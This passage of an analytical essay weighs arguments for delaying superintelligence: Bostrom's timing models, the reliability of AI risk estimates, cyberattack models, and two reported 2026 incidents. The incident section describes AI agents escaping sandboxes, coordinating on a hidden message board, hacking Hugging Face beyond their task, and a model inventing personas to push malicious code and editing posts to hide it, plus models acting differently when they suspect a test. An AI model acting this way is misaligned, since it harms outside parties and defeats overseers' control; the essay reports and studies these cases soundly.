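Discounting delays the launch when superintelligence only makes life longer, since most of the extra years are far away. It can bring the launch forward when life also becomes much better, because an impatient person wants the improvement soon. Even if the future would be infinitely good, people would still want the best chance of reaching it, so they would wait if the risk were high and falling quickly.

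Risk aversion leads to longer waits. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Bostrom uses estimates from health economics under which doubling a lifespan makes it only about 1.7 times as valuable. Researchers could ask people only about lifespans they can imagine. Nobody knows whether the 900th year of a healthy life would seem worth much to the person living it, and if it would not, people should be more cautious than the table suggests.

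### Moving quickly, then pausing before deployment

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, because they can then study that system and use it to help with the research. In his more detailed model, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months after that point, 25 percent a year for the next 12 months, 5 or 10 percent a year for the next five years, and 2 percent a year after that.

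On these assumptions, the risk nearly halves in the first 16 months. If a system ready today had a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, people should wait 16 months before deploying it fully. At a 5 percent risk they should wait about four months, and at 80 percent a little over six years.

When Bostrom also lets people choose how fast to develop the system, many of the results favour speeding up. Suppose the system would normally take five years to build, the initial risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, and safety research reduces that risk by 5 percent a year until it is built. The best plan is to build the system immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 16 months, launching it 3.7 years early. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But if the initial risk were 95 percent, people should take the full five years and then wait another five.

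The exact length of the pause mostly reflects Bostrom's own assumptions. He assumes that research slows down at four months, 16 months and just over six years, so the best time to launch often falls on one of those points. Nobody has measured how long the fast periods would last. The strategy also requires that developers can control a finished system while they study it. The Hugging Face intrusion is a reason to doubt that a more capable system would be harmless until its release.

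Bostrom also adds safety tests to the model. Developers start out not knowing whether the risk is 1 percent, 99 percent or one of five levels in between, and they run a new test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 percent risk of catastrophe fails a test 30 percent of the time. The best plan is a rule for responding to test results, much like Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit. In one version, where the system is ready today, developers following this rule launch after an average of 1.4 years if the initial risk was really 1 percent and after 8.9 years if it was 99 percent.

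Testing can lengthen or shorten the wait before launch. In that version, it raises the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 percent. In another, where research stays productive for longer, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk. Testing improves the overall outcome in both versions, but only if the people in charge act on the results.

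### Counting future generations

Bostrom (2003) reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical waste*, where he counted everyone who might ever live. He argued that a vast number of people could one day live happy lives across the reachable universe, and that each year of delay loses some of those lives. He still concluded that standard utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should concentrate on safety rather than speed.

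For example, suppose civilisation could last a billion years. A one-year delay loses a billionth of that time, while an extra percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth of it on average, so it would be worth waiting up to ten million years to remove that point. Bostrom thought utilitarians who count only existing people should accept a modified version of this conclusion. His 2026 models show that the modification can be large, because existing people would not live through even a century's delay.

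A small change to the 2026 formula shows the contrast. Suppose that all that matters is whether humanity survives, and that other dangers, such as nuclear war, have a 0.1 percent chance of destroying it each year until a successful launch (an invented figure). People should then launch when the risk from AI reaches

0.001 / (0.001 + *k*).

If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the optimal wait is about 38 years instead of nine. If the risk falls by 1 percent a year, the optimal wait is about 170 years, whereas in Bostrom's basic model it is best to launch immediately.

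Giving future people even a little weight also makes the wait much longer. A reader of Bostrom's paper recalculated the waits for people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the wait rises from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch would be about 6 percent instead of 19, and people could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

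Counting future people does not always favour caution, though. Jones's model includes them, and when he lowered the discount rate to give them more weight, the highest acceptable risk rose to 91 percent if AI halved the death rate, because every later generation would also live longer. If AI left the death rate unchanged, the highest acceptable risk fell to 3 percent (both with *γ* at 2 and unlimited wealth). But Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. On the same figures, getting the same AI a year later would lose only about half a percent of the future's value, so a year of research would justify the delay if it cut the risk by much more than half a percentage point.

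### Objections to counting only existing people

The online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* contains the main objections, along with Bostrom's replies. Jan Kulveit, who researches AI alignment, argued that life expectancy leaves out much of what living people want, including happy lives for their children, the world's survival, and, for some, a world they understand. He also expected people to quote the paper as general support for speeding up AI, without its qualifications.

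Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected more strongly to leaving out future people. He said that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. He also complained that the paper states some conclusions without repeating the assumption behind them. The comparison with surgery, for example, assumes that only people alive now matter.

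Bostrom replied that he does not consider this the correct view overall. It may be one part of a more plausible view, and he finds it useful to work out what each part implies before combining them. He agreed that people care about their children, but said they also care about their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. He added that governments spend far more on the present population than on future generations, so his approach is closer to ordinary politics than his earlier work was. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

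Bostrom's method is reasonable, because nobody can judge a mixed view without knowing what its parts imply. But Habryka's last point matters more for policy. A government that gave future people only a little weight would still count human extinction as a great loss beyond the deaths it caused, and the reader's recalculation shows how much even a modest sacrifice for future people could lengthen the wait.

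Jones and Bostrom both treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people, because each person faces the same risk in either case. Jones notes that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. Neither model includes outcomes worse than death, such as permanent enslavement by whoever controls the AI.

### What decides between a rush and a long delay

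The table shows results from the timing formula, without discounting, for a risk that starts at 50 percent. The last two rows use the version of the formula for humanity's survival.

| What counts | Yearly fall in risk | Effect of a successful launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people's lifespans | 1% | Life expectancy of 1,400 years | None |
| Existing people's lifespans | 90% | Life expectancy of 1,400 years | 1.7 years |
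| Existing people's lifespans | 10% | Life expectancy of 1,400 years | 9 years |
| Existing people's lifespans | 10% | Life expectancy of 60 years | 20 years |
| Humanity's survival | 10% | No further danger of extinction | 38 years |
| Humanity's survival | 1% | No further danger of extinction | 170 years |

The same kind of model can therefore support a rush, a short pause or a delay longer than anyone's lifetime. The choice of whose lives count matters most when safety research is slow. The other decisive inputs are the initial risk, how fast research reduces it, how much longer or better life would become, and how many people would die during the wait. Discounting and risk aversion can also change the answer, particularly in Jones's model, where raising risk aversion (*γ*) from 1 to 2 cuts the best period of AI use from 40 years to less than five.

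Some of these inputs are moral choices that no experiment can settle. Others are factual, but nobody has measured how much a year of research reduces the risk of extinction, and the starting probabilities come mainly from expert judgement. Bostrom says his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

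## How reliable the probabilities in risk models are

There have been no AI catastrophes to count, so risk modellers estimate the probability of one from expert surveys, forecasting tournaments, and arguments that split the path to disaster into steps and multiply the steps' probabilities. Engineers once estimated the risks of nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle with little experience of accidents, and decades of operation have since tested their estimates.

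### Asking the experts

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In the 2023 survey, it asked how likely they thought future AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Among 1,321 respondents, the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

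A risk model that treats every researcher as equally credible should use the mean estimate, but people usually quote the median, which is less than a third as large. Suppose nine out of ten weather forecasters rule out rain and the tenth is certain of it. Someone who trusts all ten equally should put the chance of rain at 10 percent, although the median forecast is zero. However, a few careless answers of 90 percent can raise the mean a lot.

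The exact wording seems to matter less. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four versions of the question got similar answers in 2023, with a median of 5 percent for most and 10 percent for one.

It is less clear whom the answers represent. AI Impacts wrote to 18,459 working email addresses and heard back from 2,778 people, or 15 percent. If half of them put the risk at 5 percent or more, only about one in 13 of the researchers contacted are known to hold that view. Those who didn't reply may think the same, or they may have ignored the email because the subject doesn't worry them. Selection can have a large effect. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question more than two years later, the median answer was around 50 percent.

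In May and June, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurately predicting world events. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow, and at 10 percent if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

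Surveys with a lower bar for catastrophe give much higher probabilities. The 272 experts in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or harm on the scale of a collapse of democratic norms. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave at most a 25 percent chance of an AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2031. Both results can be right if the 18 risks overlap heavily or if most of the expected harm can't be measured in deaths or dollars. Experts who answer 24 separate questions may also fail to check what combined probability their answers imply.

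### The existential risk tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which was more demanding than a survey. Over several months, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. They could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others. Because nobody could be paid after correctly predicting extinction, the organisers rewarded long-range answers by how well each person predicted what other participants would say.

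The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). The specialists also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter answering 0.25 percent or less and another quarter answering 12 percent or more.

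Few participants changed their minds. The institute later asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports an even wider gap between their estimates. The concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent.

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, including four about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

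| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. These four questions are weaker evidence than four independent questions would be, because they all depended on how fast language models improved. Anyone who misjudged that pace would have got all four wrong. Across all subjects in the tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended past trends.

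People who were more accurate on the short-range questions did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of extinction, so the 2025 results don't show whether 3 percent or 0.38 percent is closer to the truth. They do give forecasters who were surprised by AI's progress, and who think speed adds to the danger, a reason to revise upwards. In 2026, the experts put the risk of catastrophe at 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Ignoring anything in between, a forecaster who accepts those figures and raises the chance of rapid progress from 20 to 80 percent should raise the risk of catastrophe from 3.6 to 8.4 percent.

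Forecasters may still be too slow to adjust. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a skilled person. Both groups' medians were about three and a half hours, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. A model reached three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

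The gap between extinction estimates matters more in some models than in others. In Bostrom's basic model, which counts only existing people's lifespans, estimates of 0.38 percent and 3 percent both lead to an immediate launch. In the version that counts only humanity's survival, with the risk falling by 10 percent a year, 0.38 percent still leads to an immediate launch, but 3 percent leads to a wait of about 11 years.

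### Multiplying the steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took a different approach in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He divided the argument that power-seeking AI could end human control into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

1. By 2070, people are able to build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms the best humans at important tasks (65 percent).
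2. They have strong incentives to build and use it (80 percent).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but are still attractive to use (40 percent).
4. Some of the systems seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 percent).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 percent).
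6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Multiplied together, these make about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised the total to roughly 10 percent, apparently without publishing new figures for the steps.

This method lets critics say exactly where they disagree. Someone in 2026 who thinks the first step is now 95 percent certain, and accepts the rest, gets a total of 7.5 percent. But small differences in the steps can change the total a lot. It would be 1.6 percent if every step were 10 percentage points less likely, and 13 percent if every step were 10 points more likely, with the last one capped at 100 percent. The list also describes only one route to disaster, so even a perfect calculation would leave out the others, such as the deliberate misuse of AI.

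*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest, adapted Carlsmith's steps and asked 42 people interested in AI risk how likely each one was. Their average answers multiply to 18.7 percent, but the essay's best estimate is about 1.6 percent. The two figures differ because people are very unsure about each step, and a chain of steps can be no more likely than its least likely step.

Suppose a disaster requires two steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 2 percent or 98 percent, and we don't know which. In three of the four possible cases, at least one step is unlikely, so the risk of disaster is 2 percent or less. In the fourth, it is 96 percent. We would then probably live in a low-risk world, but the average risk across the four cases would still be 25 percent.

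Expected losses depend on that average, so a formula for delay should use it instead of the essay's 1.6 percent. The essay's more useful conclusion is that people should spend more on finding out which kind of world they live in. This is the argument for waiting to learn, and it is strongest when the possible answers are as far apart as 2 and 96 percent.

### Nuclear reactors

The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large attempt to calculate the chance of a disaster in a complex machine from the reliability of its parts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study's two main tools. A fault tree starts with a disaster and works back to the failures that could combine to cause it. An event tree starts with one fault, such as a leak, and follows what happens as each safety system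 works or fails.

The study put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 for each year that a reactor runs. Commercial reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate there should have been about one meltdown. There have been five major ones: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the study covered American reactors and Chernobyl had a very different design. The three meltdowns at Fukushima also had a single cause. The United States has had one meltdown in about 5,000 reactor-years. If the study's estimate was correct, there was a 22 percent chance of at least one meltdown in that time, so the American record doesn't refute the estimate. The worldwide record suggests the estimate was too low by a factor of three to five for reactors in general.

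The calculation was weakest where one event could disable several safeguards. Suppose a pump and its backup each fail one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. If a flood also stops both pumps one time in 1,000, both fail about one time in 900, and better pumps would barely lower that risk. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled most of the backup generators at once. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979.

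The accident at Three Mile Island two months later supported the study's finding that small leaks, minor faults and human error contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on. A valve stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The review group had also thought the method sound and recommended using it more, and regulators did so after the accident.

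### The Space Shuttle

After the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and crew. Working engineers said about 1 in 100, while managers said 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

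The Shuttle flew 135 times, and NASA lost two orbiters, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, or about 1 in 68 flights. The chance of losing at least two was 39 percent if the engineers' estimate was right and less than one in a million if the managers' was.

The engineers' figure agreed with the record of earlier rockets. A range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type that failed on Challenger, and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that special care might bring the rate down to somewhat below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The managers had no comparable evidence. When earlier flights returned with damaged seals, they also took this as proof that the damage was tolerable, when they should have concluded that the seals were not working as designed.

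Even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights. Near the end of the programme, NASA recalculated the risk using what it had learned since, and estimated it at around 1 in 10 for the first flights and 1 in 90 for the last.

As with reactors, detailed models were useful for finding weak points. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck, who studied the Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles for NASA, warned that insulation falling from the fuel tank was a danger. In 2003 a piece of that insulation destroyed Columbia, although it broke a carbon panel on the edge of the wing rather than a tile.

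AI forecasters have much less evidence to go on than the Shuttle's engineers, who had a record of 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 of which failed. No such record exists for superintelligent systems. In both cases, though, there is reason to be suspicious of very low risk estimates from people who want to launch.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained in 2010 why very small estimates deserve that suspicion. They were discussing fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. A safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its reasoning is correct. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

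P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake. If it does, the risk is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a mistake therefore contributes a risk of one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's estimate. A second, independent argument would help reduce that risk, but making the report's calculation more precise would not.

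American physicists made a mistake of this kind in 1954, when they expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about 6 megatons. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react, but it did, and the test released 15.

The possibility of faulty reasoning matters most for the lowest estimates. The sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.12 percent. If there is a 5 percent chance that their reasoning is badly wrong and that the true risk is 10 percent, the total rises fivefold to 0.6 percent. The concerned group's estimate is 20 percent. With the same 5 percent chance of error, and a true risk of 0.1 percent in that case, the total falls only to 19 percent. Possible error is therefore a much better reason to reject a claim that AI is almost perfectly safe than a claim that it is fairly dangerous. But the chance and size of an error are also guesses,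 and they can't be calculated from a model.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of extinction risk from AI. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all of them fail here:

- **Past cases.** Insurers can predict car accidents because they have records of similar drivers. Nothing in the past resembles the loss of control over a superintelligent machine.
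- **Theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids that nobody has seen hit the Earth, because the sizes and frequencies of small impacts follow a pattern. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI.
- **Personal judgement.** This leaves "feelings dressed up as numbers", and they differ by a factor of 100 or more.

They think a good track record doesn't make a forecaster's personal judgement reliable here, because the usual scoring methods barely penalise exaggerating the probability of rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1 percent. With a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show that the first is better. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, since people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it.

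Their last argument is that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine, and that a stranger's hunch doesn't meet this standard. They want governments to choose policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, replied that people who refuse to give probabilities still rely on them. Calling a risk "negligible" is a vague forecast. When researchers asked 23 NATO officers what phrases such as "probable" meant to them, their answers varied widely. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) similarly argues that a claim that uses the word "significantly" is harder to prove wrong than one that gives a number.

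Hickman also argued that unusual events can be predictable enough to be worth forecasting. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34 percent in mid-December 2021. It jumped to 70 percent on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February.

Hickman is right that avoiding numbers does not avoid the judgement behind them. But the Ukraine forecast is a poor guide to forecasting extinction, because troops were visibly gathering, many countries had invaded their neighbours before, and the outcome was known within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can check an extinction forecast in this way, and a government would be foolish to treat 3 percent and 5 percent as meaningfully different.

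They go too far in concluding that restrictions should be ruled out. One of their readers asked how they can be confident that restricting AI would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. They also wrote that if any of the estimates deserve weight, the superforecasters' lower ones do. The 2025 results weaken that advice, since the specialists had predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters.

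Another reader objected that a single probability of doom doesn't show how much a policy would reduce it. The same gap weakened Commonweal's argument from a survey. The forecasters also had to assume some level of safety work and regulation, and they probably didn't all assume the same one.

### Modelling cyberattacks

Since 2025 several groups have tried to calculate narrower risks from AI, starting with cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine types of attack, from simple email fraud to spying by governments. For each type, the expected damage in a year is

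attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

They first estimated each factor for attackers who use little or no AI. To estimate the chance of success, they split an attack into stages, such as breaking in and moving through the network, and multiplied the stages' probabilities, much as Carlsmith did. Then they asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve problems of a given difficulty on two standard hacking tests. Nine security experts answered for one type of attack, ransomware against smaller companies. For the other types of attack, the team used a language model to play five different experts.

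With the best AI of late 2025, estimated damage rose in seven of the nine types. The decreases in the other two, government spying and ransomware against large companies, may partly be a side effect of the method, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates had. On questions that both humans and simulated experts answered, the humans expected far larger increases in total damage, sometimes more than ten times as large. Errors compound because this kind of model multiplies its factors. If AI raises each of the four factors by half, damage grows fivefold, compared with less than two and a half times if it raises each by a quarter. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

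*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar calculation to compare ways of releasing a model. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a likely range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It bases the model's abilities on a simulated attack that takes 32 steps to gain control of a company network. No model completed the attack before 2026. That spring, GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

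They calculated that the developer of a model as capable as Mythos Preview would have to limit attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what full public access would give them to keep the extra damage below $1 billion a year. This implies that full public access would add about $67 billion in damage a year. Most of the inputs are their own guesses, and the ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate, since two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3 to 56 percent. When they tried the same method on biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a threshold.

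Estimates like these are still much easier to check than a probability of extinction. Criminals attack computers all the time, so researchers have many outcomes to count, and they can test separate stages of an attack without waiting for a disaster. They can also check some forecasts within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and to $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031 they expect $46 billion if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, a large enough gap for researchers to tell from the reported losses which forecast was closer.

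It will be harder to tell how much of any increase is due to AI. Reported losses were $16.6 billion in 2024 and were already rising by about a quarter a year. An extra $67 billion is about 13 percent of the world's estimated losses, and an increase of that size could easily go unnoticed when losses are already rising so fast. Jackson and colleagues note that databases of software flaws don't usually record whether AI played a part, and that as more attackers use AI, there will soon be no attacks without it to use for comparison.

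The inputs also go out of date quickly. When Murray and colleagues ran their model in October 2025, the best AI solved 55 percent of the problems on one of their two tests. By July 2026 the figure was about 93 percent, and Anterola and colleagues dropped the test because it was too easy.

Jackson and colleagues also warn that most current models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too. The Reactor Safety Study had the same difficulty with failures that share a cause. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions and looking for results they share. Two models may give very different estimates of the total damage and still rank the same safeguard as the most useful. This kind of result held up best for reactors and the Shuttle.

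Nobody can check a model of losing control of AI against past disasters. Jackson and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because such a model is meant to prevent the event that would test it. They recommend checking the parts separately. Researchers can measure, for example, how often a system tries to get out of a test environment and how often a monitor catches it.

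## Incidents and tests of AI systems as grounds for slowing

A third argument for delay starts from what AI systems have already done. AI agents have broken into another company's computers, so showing that something can go wrong no longer requires an analogy with leaded petrol or an estimate of extinction risk. Two incidents from July 2026 are especially well documented because the organisations running the tests published long accounts of their own failures.

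### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access, but all the agents could install software from one internal server.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents began leaving each other messages on a server during training in May and also found a way to reach the internet through it. An internal team saw signs of both in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a security problem on the server in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. Engineers rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI restarted its tests. By 8 July the agents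 had a new message board and were back on the internet.

The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, mostly running an unreleased research model, used the message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

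Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, but within hours they worked out how to generate the flags anyway. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they obtained each flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

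OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They later gained control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI learned of its agents' role only after an alert three days later.

The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One stopped because of this, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack and found that over 90 percent quickly joined in.

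OpenAI's later tests were more encouraging. When it gave the agents the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT, their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold in some comparisons. Its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI ran these checks on an incident it had already studied closely, and the next one may differ. METR could not test whether the results would hold for other incidents, because it had no access to the main model and had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards.

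### The British test of Mythos 5

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a similar exercise in which agents had to find protected data in a simulated network. The institute left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see the models' full abilities.

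UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. The institute also wrote that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

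Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent. That isn't a reliable rate even for this test. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task look impossible to complete within the rules, although Mythos 5 sometimes misbehaved when it had everything it needed.

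Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated, so the institute tested whether that mistake explained the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, took the model's summary of its own work from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, with another program imitating the internet. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 attacked every time. When they asked it directly, it usually said an attack would harm a real person. When they finally added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

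A lack of information therefore doesn't explain the behaviour. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model may have been reasoning towards the conclusion that let it finish the task.

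Five other models, including two from OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. Mythos 5 was the most extreme. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that it began the attack in 83 percent of Anthropic's replays from one point in the original run, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never attacked in the institute's replays.

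### What the tests can establish

Both incidents happened in unusual conditions. The agents were supposed to hack something, and they had fewer safeguards than the versions customers use. Some tasks had no solution. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. These conditions are very different from ordinary office use, such as asking a chatbot to tidy a spreadsheet.

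This weakness in the evidence is serious for decisions about releasing a product. It matters much less for decisions about what companies do internally, because they do run powerful models with reduced safeguards on very hard tasks. The incidents are therefore better grounds for slowing training and internal use until containment improves than for keeping an ordinary chatbot from the public.

Another difficulty is that models behave differently when they suspect a test. A model may attack more readily if it thinks its victims are simulated, or behave better than usual if it thinks somebody is checking its conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues believe this partly explains Opus 5.5's good results, and they left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it too often recognised them as simulations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)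 reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about how much of the improvement is due to better training.

Until someone resolves this, bad results deserve more weight than good ones. An attack in a simulation still counts as evidence even if the model said that nobody real was involved, because Mythos 5 said the same about a real maintainer. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weak evidence of how it will behave when it doesn't suspect one. UK AISI had the same reservation about an earlier, more reassuring study, in which two Anthropic models never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research.

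### Whether people can keep up

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, from November 2026, estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. Length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now manage up to 27 hours on a newer set of tasks. Most of the tasks involve software, so the trend does not measure danger directly.

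At that rate, task length grows tenfold in a year. This matters for the second condition, that extra time reduces the harm, because safety decisions go out of date. The UK institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as capabilities advanced. If an organisation reviewed such a decision once a year, by the end of the year it would be applying the decision to models that could handle tasks ten times as long. Slower progress would leave more time to notice that an old precaution no longer works.

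But extra time helps only if people use it. Almost eight weeks passed between the first sightings of the message board and OpenAI's discovery of the attack. The company needed better communication between its teams, which a slower training schedule would not have provided. Faster AI can also speed up safety work. METR's three investigators got through about 1,300 very long transcripts in six days only because AI agents did much of the reading, although the investigators found that the agents were often unreliable.

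### From an incident to a catastrophe

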